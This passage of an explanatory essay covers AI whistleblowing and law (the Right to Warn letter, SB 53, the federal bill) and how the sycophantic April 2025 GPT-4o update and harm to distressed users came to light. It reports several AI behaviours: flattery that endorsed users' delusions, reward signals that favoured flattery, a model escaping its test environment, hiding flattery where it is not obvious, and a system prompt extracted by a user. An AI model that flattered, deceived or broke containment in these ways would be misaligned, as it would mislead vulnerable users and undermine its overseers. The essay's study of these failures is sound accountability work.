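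It is harder to say what else the clause kept from the public. Gretchen Krueger resigned on 14 May and, once she was free to do so, criticised OpenAI's record on taking responsibility. Without the clause, former staff might also have backed the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, though that is a guess. Sceptics pointed out that most of what Kokotajlo and others revealed in 2024 was about the contracts themselves, and little was about dangerous models. If so, the agreement's exposure hurt OpenAI more than suppressing criticism had helped it.

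### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the release, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, and the other six, including four current OpenAI employees, stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still working at either company. The eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

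The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. They would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns about risks in public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
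4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

In effect, the signers were asking for fire-alarm oversight in its original sense, where channels for complaints are set up beforehand. They thought this was necessary because governments knew so little. They wrote that AI companies had only weak obligations to share information about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

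The demand about confidential information would be the hardest for a company to accept. The signers offered a compromise in which staff would try an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, before going public. But they did not say who would decide whether the process was adequate, and a worried employee and their employer would probably disagree. Some confidential information about AI is also dangerous in itself, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. The signers accepted that people should avoid publishing more than they needed to, but each person would still have to judge how much that was.

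The signers also pointed to a gap in ordinary whistleblower law, since many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but generally protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. They give the recent example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during cybersecurity tests and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body.

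OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Critics, including Platformer that same week, made a better objection when they said the letter described almost no actual failures. The signers raised concerns ranging from inequality to human extinction, but their letter described nothing that had gone wrong in a test or a launch.

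There are two fairly good defences of the letter's lack of concrete cases. OpenAI had released former employees from promises not to criticise it, but they still had to keep its confidential information secret, which would normally include details of a failed test. The letter was also a request for a way to report problems, so the lack of reports in it is less damning than it looks. Still, the signers were asking the public to take a lot on trust, and a couple of concrete cases, even old ones, would have made the letter much more persuasive.

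### The complaint to the securities regulator

In a much more specific complaint dated 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to act over the company's employment and exit agreements. Later that month, the Washington Post published the letter that set out their case, and Senator Warren's office (2024) quotes its main charges. The whistleblowers said that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that staff had to keep the agreements secret and give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

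An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report to the SEC. A company can break the rule by imposing an agreement that would silence them, and the SEC does not have to show that anyone kept quiet because of it. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

Recklessness is often legal, and the SEC complaint cleverly got around this problem by focusing on OpenAI's contracts. The complainants did not have to prove that any model was dangerous, and anyone could check what the contracts said. They argued that the SEC should act against OpenAI despite its reforms, because other companies would learn from whatever the SEC did. No outcome of the complaint appears to have become public.

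### What Congress asked and what OpenAI answered

Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024. Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement provisions for all current and former employees, a broader claim than the "majority" of former staff in Bloomberg's report. The staff handbook prohibited retaliation and made clear that employees could report to any government agency. Since March 2024, staff had also been able to raise concerns anonymously, including about AI safety, through an "Integrity Line".

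If so, the line was already open in June, when four current OpenAI employees, who withheld their names, demanded an anonymous way to raise concerns. They may not have known about it, but more likely it wasn't what they wanted, since they had asked for a process that people could verify was anonymous and that also reached regulators and outside experts.

Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan followed a week later. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it. These questions were useful because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether few reports meant that the company had few problems or that employees distrusted the hotline. Answering was voluntary, as Congress did not use its power to compel testimony.

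Warren and Trahan wrote in their letter that the open letter's signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words do not appear in the open letter. The New York Times had quoted them from Kokotajlo's resignation email, so Warren and Trahan attributed one man's view to the whole group, including two people who had never worked at OpenAI. They made a sharper point about timing, observing that OpenAI employees seemed to air their concerns publicly only after a product had come out. Their example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Washington Post did not publish a former employee's description of the model's safety work as "rushed and not very solid" until July.

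On 17 September Saunders testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) gives details that the open letter lacked. He told senators that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities but thought it had repeatedly prioritised release over rigour.

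No user or outside researcher could have discovered those security holes. Saunders had left OpenAI in February, so the public learned of them at least seven months after he noticed them. He gave no dates and did not describe the weaknesses. That was sensible if some of them might still have existed, but it left senators with little to check. A regulator with the power to inspect could have investigated OpenAI's security directly.

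### What the companies put in writing

Saunders asked the senators for a clear point of contact and legal protection for employees who came forward. Over the next two years, companies and governments introduced several measures that partly met this request.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Which reports | Status in late 2026 | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | OpenAI's staff | AI safety concerns; breaches of law or company policy | Public since October 2024 | No public figures |
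| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's staff | Breaches of its own safety policy | Anonymous reporting promised in October 2024; full whistleblowing policy due December 2025 | No public figures |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers; safety staff get more | Violations of law; for safety staff, catastrophic risks too | In force since January 2026 | First official summary due from January 2027 |
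| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees; contractors too in a 2026 version | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Not passed | None |
| EU reporting channel | People who work with or for a model's provider | Breaches of the AI Act | Open since November 2025 | No public figures |

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its full policy on raising concerns. The same month, Anthropic promised not to do two things OpenAI had been doing: using nondisparagement clauses in ways that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and forbidding people to reveal that such clauses existed.

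Even if a company keeps promises like these, employees who distrust it may not report problems, and it may ignore the problems they do report. It can also rewrite the promises. They are useful to outsiders mainly because an employee can later cite the text to show that the company broke its word.

### California's SB 53

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which gives some of these promises legal force. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also set up an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief the board every quarter.

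According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken the law can tell the authorities. That includes violations of the company's framework, which is now legally binding. Only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

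If SB 53 had been in force from 2022 and had applied to OpenAI, an employee who learned that a model was going to skip a safety review promised in the company's framework could have told the state's attorney general with legal protection. The 2023 theft from OpenAI's forum would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident, because the hacker did not take a model. Saunders would have had the same protection for reporting the holes in OpenAI's security if they contradicted what the framework claimed. Otherwise he would have had to argue that they created a risk of catastrophe and that his job was one the law covers. The signers of the open letter would have had no protection for writing it, since SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosures.

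The law doesn't cover contractors, though AI companies often hire them to test models. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, although an employee can also sue for damages. LawAI adds that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, and that the law does not explicitly stop them from trying. As of late January 2026, LawAI counted only two developers publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large enough to be required to provide the internal reporting channel.

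The protections were stronger in early drafts. The San Francisco Public Press found that opponents had strongly objected to them and that legislators had edited them heavily before the final vote. When it asked Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to explain the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details. Luskin (2025) was disappointed by the result too, but welcomed the requirement to post employees' rights in the workplace. That requirement matters because many OpenAI staff signed a contract that they might not have had to sign.

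It will be hard to tell whether the law works, because the California Legislature exempted employees' reports from public-records requests. There is a good reason for the exemption, since a published report could identify its author, but outsiders will have to rely on the attorney general's anonymised yearly summaries.

In January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the firing came within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But even if OpenAI did fire her for objecting, SB 53 might not have protected her, because its list of catastrophic risks doesn't include harm to children who use a chatbot.

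### The federal bill

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, almost a year after the Vox article. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and would not require that fifty people be at risk. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court, and could get the job back and double the lost pay. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's CITP, adds that an employment contract could not waive these rights.

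Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee to support the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*), but by June 2026 the committee had not acted. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, also covering contractors, as an amendment to the yearly defence bill. In July Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original bill in October.

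AIWI (2026), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, wants Congress to pass the bill, preferably in a stronger form. Its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, which describes three gaps in the bill. The bill would make a secrecy agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but would not punish a company for imposing one. It would not cover unpaid outside researchers, whose access to a model the company can cut off. It also does not clearly treat taking back someone's equity as retaliation.

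The last gap matters a lot because OpenAI's threats all concerned equity. A court might decide that the bill forbids both cancelling units and blocking their sale, but an employee with most of their savings in units they can't sell would take a big risk to find out. Sayidali and colleagues think one more sentence would settle the question of equity clawbacks. It would be worth naming tender offers in that sentence too.

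### Europe, New York and the press

The European Union's AI Act had made more of the dangerous conduct unlawful, so the EU had less need to protect people who report dangers that are legal. In November 2025, its AI Office opened an online channel where people who work with or for a model's provider can anonymously report suspected breaches. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who make such reports from retaliation. The directive also covers contractors and, as LawAI notes, whistleblowers' family members, which is useful because couples in the industry often both work for AI companies. It sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act. It is uncertain how much of this would help an engineer in San Francisco with an American contract.

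New York already had a broader whistleblower law than California's. It protects contractors, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger even if no law has been broken. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to use it and directed them to a secure website that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Staff at frontier companies are more likely to live in California, so New York's law covers fewer of them.

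Many insiders still prefer to take their concerns to reporters. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Axios report on disputes inside the two companies, which drew on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Some employees feared that their companies' internal models were becoming too powerful to ever release safely, and suspected that their leaders put winning the race first. Accounts from so many interviews are harder to dismiss than a single account, but the public cannot know who the sources are or what they saw. Sources have little legal incentive to come forward by name, since neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects employees who talk to journalists.

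## How users exposed the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT users complained so much about a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model, that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The new version flattered people absurdly and endorsed some terrible ideas. Unlike OpenAI employees who wanted to warn the public, users didn't have to worry about their savings or confidentiality agreements.

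### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality", as reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

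Users started complaining right away. One asked ChatGPT, in deliberately terrible spelling, to estimate their IQ, and it guessed 130 to 145, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). Another asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

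On Friday 25 April, Altman agreed with a user who said the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and promised to fix it. On Sunday he called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April. The developer Simon Willison found it short on detail but was much happier with the fuller account OpenAI published on 2 May.

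OpenAI made its first fix two days after the complaints began and finished the rollback after four. Microsoft had needed about two weeks to rein in Bing in February 2023. OpenAI could act faster partly because it still had the old version to restore.

### How thumbs-up ratings can teach a model to flatter

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several qualities, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. Each score is a reward signal, and the weights OpenAI gives these signals determine what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. OpenAI also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting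 sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

- honest reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering reply: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

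The flattering reply wins when 0.8*w* is greater than 0.3, which means when approval has more than 37.5% of the weight.

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 45% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The main signal scores the honest reply higher by the same margin in the last row as in the first, but it counts for less. An engineer who raised the other signal's weight from 20% to 30% would see the same reply win, and might reasonably expect another small increase to be harmless too.

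OpenAI has not published its real weights, and its explanation is still fairly general. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) suggests a likely mechanism. OpenAI probably trained a separate model to predict which replies would get a thumbs-up, and used its predictions as the reward. The chatbot could then learn to write whatever scored well with that model, and when there are several rewards, reinforcement learning tends to increase the one that is easiest to increase. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply, which is what users do when they click the thumbs-up button.

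Outsiders at first suspected the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had got ChatGPT to reveal its instructions from before and after the Sunday fix. The old ones told it to try to match the user's "vibe", and the new ones told it to avoid "sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, encouraged this theory by writing on X that the system message launched with the update had unintended effects. Willison (2025) initially described the old prompt as the cause, then added a correction. OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase about vibes was not to blame, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. Georgetown Law was still quoting McLaughlin's explanation in July.

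The mistake is understandable, because users could extract the system prompt but couldn't see the reward signals. It would also have led to the wrong fix, because new instructions can't simply switch off flattery that a model has learned in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Mikhail Parakhin, who had run Bing during its own two weeks of problems and had since left Microsoft, pointed out that such flattery becomes embedded in the model.

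### Why OpenAI's checks did not stop the release

OpenAI tested the model with fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. But it had no release test that tracked sycophancy, even though sycophancy was against its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the release process.

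OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly tested whether the model would help a malicious user do harm, though they also covered some high-stakes questions, including ones about suicide and health. They were unlikely to catch the model flattering an ordinary user who wanted an opinion on a business plan. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but it had used them more to track progress than to delay a launch. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and it did not say whether this update was red-teamed.

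The update did very well in A/B testing. Engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to a handful, and a version known internally as HH did best with users. They preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day, four employees told the Times. But the tests counted thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then used thumbs-ups to judge whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to flatter users would therefore do well on the tests, even though its flattery was the reason OpenAI should not have released it.

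The remaining check was hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH, the version being tested, felt off, but OpenAI gave more weight to its metrics and released it.

Lambert has some sympathy for the decision. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check and that nearly all of them looked good. Slightly odd models are common, and testers often struggle to say what is wrong, so researchers learn to trust what they can measure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* is much harsher. Mowshowitz would give the testers a veto. If they agreed that something was wrong, OpenAI would have to find out what it was, or persuade them otherwise, before launching.

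Letting testers veto an update like this one seems reasonable, since users already had a working model and a short delay would have done them little harm. Such a veto would be easier to assess if OpenAI revealed how often its testers had objected to versions that turned out fine. They were right about HH, but testers who objected to half of all candidates would also be right some of the time.

It is also unclear who they would have had to persuade. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not name the person who made the final decision. A July 2025 Georgetown Law brief by four former chief technologists and AI officials at federal agencies had listed this among its open questions.

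### How much OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI and the New York Times give different accounts of the testers' objection. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

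These accounts differ less than they seem to. Over-the-top validation is partly a matter of tone, so OpenAI may have been describing the same objection more vaguely. Its statement could also be literally true if the testers used the word "sycophancy" on Slack but not in their formal feedback. OpenAI admitted in the same sentence that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

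The Times's version is probably the better guide to what people knew. Three employees described the channel, and OpenAI could easily have checked whether it existed. But they were speaking about seven months later, after the testers had been proved right, and people tend to remember their own warnings as clearer than they were. The article also gives no date for the channel, except that it came before the decision to release. Slack messages have timestamps, so one of the lawsuits against OpenAI may eventually settle the matter.

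Even by OpenAI's own account, someone noticed that something was wrong before any ordinary user complained. If the Times is right, they had also correctly identified the problem, and OpenAI's statement that "we didn't catch this before launch" would be too favorable to the company.

Some people went further and suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert was surprised by how many respected people in AI believed this. He blamed a training error that the tests had missed, and said that the people who shape models' behaviour at AI companies don't think about keeping users hooked at all. That may be true of the people he talked to, but others at OpenAI cared about it a good deal. By April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for Turley's product team, and HH did well on it. There is no good evidence that anyone at OpenAI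 wanted a sycophantic chatbot. It seems more likely that the company wanted one people would come back to, and didn't look hard enough at why they came back.

### What the users' complaints added

The testers had lost the argument because the numbers showed that users liked HH. That was hard to maintain once users were mocking it in public. Users also had evidence that anyone could understand, such as a screenshot of ChatGPT admiring a plan to sell excrement on a stick, which was more persuasive than a tester's feeling that something was off.

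The evidence had weaknesses. The Star's reporter asked ChatGPT a question that had produced lavish praise for someone else, and got a more modest compliment. OpenAI may already have changed the model by then, or the replies may have varied. But Reddit alone had dozens of examples, so a few unrepresentative ones would hardly have mattered.

OpenAI might have found the problem without users' complaints. It monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. But some of that feedback, such as the thumbs-up ratings, would have favoured the flattering model, and Altman had already replied to a public complaint on the Friday. The company's first statement thanked everyone who had spoken up.

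It is a little surprising that users complained, since flattery resembles the undeserved high grade in Cameron and Gordon's example. One explanation is that HH was too flattering. eWeek reported that users found the relentless positivity got in the way of actual answers. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) writes that she at first enjoyed ChatGPT's constant praise for her outline ideas and "great instincts", but later began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. An A/B test that asks people which of two replies they prefer would probably capture that early enjoyment but not the later doubt.

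Milder flattery doesn't provoke the same reaction. People had been mocking OpenAI's models for sycophancy for months before the update, according to Goedecke's *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, but OpenAI had not withdrawn anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that a company trying to train out flattery might instead teach a model to avoid it only "when it'll be obvious". Users would then stop complaining even though the model still flattered them.

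Users can also demand the wrong thing. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less sycophantic. Many people were upset because they had grown attached to the old model and felt that the new one had forgotten their rapport. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that Altman then brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI had again responded quickly to a public outcry, this time by restoring the more flattering model. By October Altman was promising a version of ChatGPT that behaved more like GPT-4o in the ways people had liked.

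### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, including personality problems, as a reason to block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try an early "alpha" version. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

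Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. The best evidence of follow-through came the next week, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had scored replies in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI had also started to measure sycophancy in its A/B tests, which it had failed to do in April. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

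These are large improvements, though they come from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI also trained the model on a sycophancy score and then judged it by what may be much the same score, so the model could learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects. The A/B results are somewhat more reassuring because they come from real conversations, but the same kind of scorer may have graded those too.

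By October 2025 OpenAI had also created a release test for emotional reliance, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published a year after the rollback, gives results for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm but no sycophancy score. OpenAI may still be running its sycophancy test without publishing the result.

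The same card describes a decision somewhat like the one in April 2025. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor on the emotional-reliance test, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users. It launched the model and said it would investigate the disparity. This decision was better founded than the earlier one because the drop was not statistically significant and OpenAI had specifically looked for bad replies in the online trial. Outsiders can't tell whether the new policy has ever blocked a launch, since there is usually no public record of versions OpenAI decides not to release.

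Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought that using them at all was risky. The company continued to learn from users' preferences. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that chooses which model answers each question, and OpenAI trains it partly on how often users prefer its responses.

The promise to communicate better is easier to check. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine AI providers on what they disclose about changes to models already in use. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points against an average of 16.4. But none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and a service for developers disclosed which dated version of a model was running the chatbot at a given time. Abraham did the scoring alone from public documents, and Bucknall then audited the evidence,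 so the exact totals are less certain than the finding about chatbot versions.

Users knew when the April 2025 update happened because Altman had announced it himself. Without such an announcement, a user who wants to raise an alarm about ChatGPT becoming strangely agreeable cannot show that OpenAI changed anything, or find out whether other people are talking to the same version.

### The version that OpenAI restored

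When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version released in late March and known internally as GG. OpenAI said GG had "more balanced" behaviour, which was probably true compared with HH. But in his post of 27 April, which Fortune printed in full, Altman had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the sycophancy, and GG was one of them. eWeek also traced the problem to an update of 27 March. The user who complained to Altman on 25 April, the day HH arrived, had said the model was like a yes-man "lately", which suggests the problem began before HH.

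OpenAI could have restored a version older than GG, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it chose GG to keep the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Early checks of the restored model gave mixed results. When CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether its reporter was a god, ChatGPT replied that no evidence supported the idea. Two weeks after the rollback, in *AI Brown-Nosing Is Becoming a Huge Problem for Society*, Wilkins described a musician who tested ChatGPT by pretending to be having a paranoid breakdown and receiving coded messages from pop singers. ChatGPT assured the musician that it was all real. Wilkins doesn't say exactly when the conversation took place, so it may have involved HH, and a single exchange proves little.

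OpenAI's own figures are better evidence. The latest version of GPT-4o available in August, more than three months after the rollback, scored almost three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5. OpenAI had also adjusted GPT-4o's system prompt by then. If the problem began with the March update, OpenAI took over four months to replace GPT-4o as the default, and withdrawing HH after four days fixed only the part that users had found ridiculous. Some people had not found the flattery ridiculous and kept talking to ChatGPT for hours a day through the spring and summer, in a few cases until they were hospitalized or died.

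## How journalists and families exposed harm to distressed chatbot users

The ChatGPT users in the worst trouble in 2025 seldom complained about it, because many of them believed what it told them. Some thought they had made a world-changing discovery, and others were confiding suicidal thoughts their families didn't know about. These conversations were private, so they weren't mocked on Reddit. OpenAI had several early warnings, but the public found out mainly from journalists and from relatives who read the chats after someone had died.

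### What OpenAI's staff saw before 2025

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI was letting other companies build products on its language model. One such product was Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance.

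Staff argued about Replika in memos and on Slack, and some said adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content. This addressed only part of Krueger's worry, since people who are unwell can trust a chatbot too much even when no erotica is involved. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this with hindsight, but she had run her tests at the time.

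OpenAI first studied its own users' emotional attachment in 2024, after it developed a more human-sounding voice for ChatGPT. Outside testers with early access had told the voice "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers worked with the MIT Media Lab on a two-part study.

For one part of *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied people already using the voice feature, comparing a random sample with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They collected 4,076 survey responses and had a language model answer simple questions about more than 3 million conversations, such as whether the user seemed lonely or whether the chatbot had used a pet name. No human read the conversations. Most were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for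 a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

The other part was an experiment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Voice users did somewhat better than text users who chatted for the same time, but this advantage faded with heavier use. People who chatted longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

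The experiment could not show that long chats caused these problems. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the time spent, so people who were getting lonelier may have chatted more. The experiment also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Its participants were light users, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest averaged under 28 minutes. The people whom journalists later found in crisis had often talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day.

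The researchers suggested that ChatGPT should nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. According to three employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't act on the idea for months. The critics had a point about the study, but a break reminder is easy to add and easy to remove if it doesn't help, so OpenAI hardly needed conclusive evidence to try one.

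### The emails of March 2025 and what monitoring missed

The researchers published their findings in March 2025. That month Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a flurry of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to some of his deputies and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar".

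The senders were delighted with ChatGPT, so their emails would have been easy to dismiss as fan mail, and Altman deserves some credit for seeing that something was wrong. OpenAI had no idea how many such people there were. Its investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

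The team was looking only for cases in which a user was trying to harm somebody else. OpenAI's safety tests before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had a similar focus. A person who stays up all night because a chatbot says he has discovered a new branch of mathematics isn't misusing the chatbot, and the product team would have taken his heavy use as a sign that he liked the product.

OpenAI had the technology to look for distressed users. Phang and colleagues had already used a language model to sort millions of conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability and dependence, and they could have added a classifier for delusions by writing another question for the model. Privacy was a better reason for caution, because people tell ChatGPT things they would not want a company to search. The study had partly addressed this by keeping human readers out and reporting only totals. OpenAI could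 have counted distressed users in the same way, though deciding what to do about any one of them would have been harder.

A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine complicates this account. Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI's software scored his messages for self-harm and repeatedly flagged them, and that the company did nothing. This can be true even if OpenAI's investigators were not searching for distress, because a filter can score each message without anyone checking whether a user's scores are getting worse. If the allegation is right, OpenAI had a record of the danger while Adam was alive, but nobody looked at it.

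The company learned more by chance. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave staff a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. Afterwards some colleagues told him about their relatives' and friends' difficult experiences.

### How the cases became public

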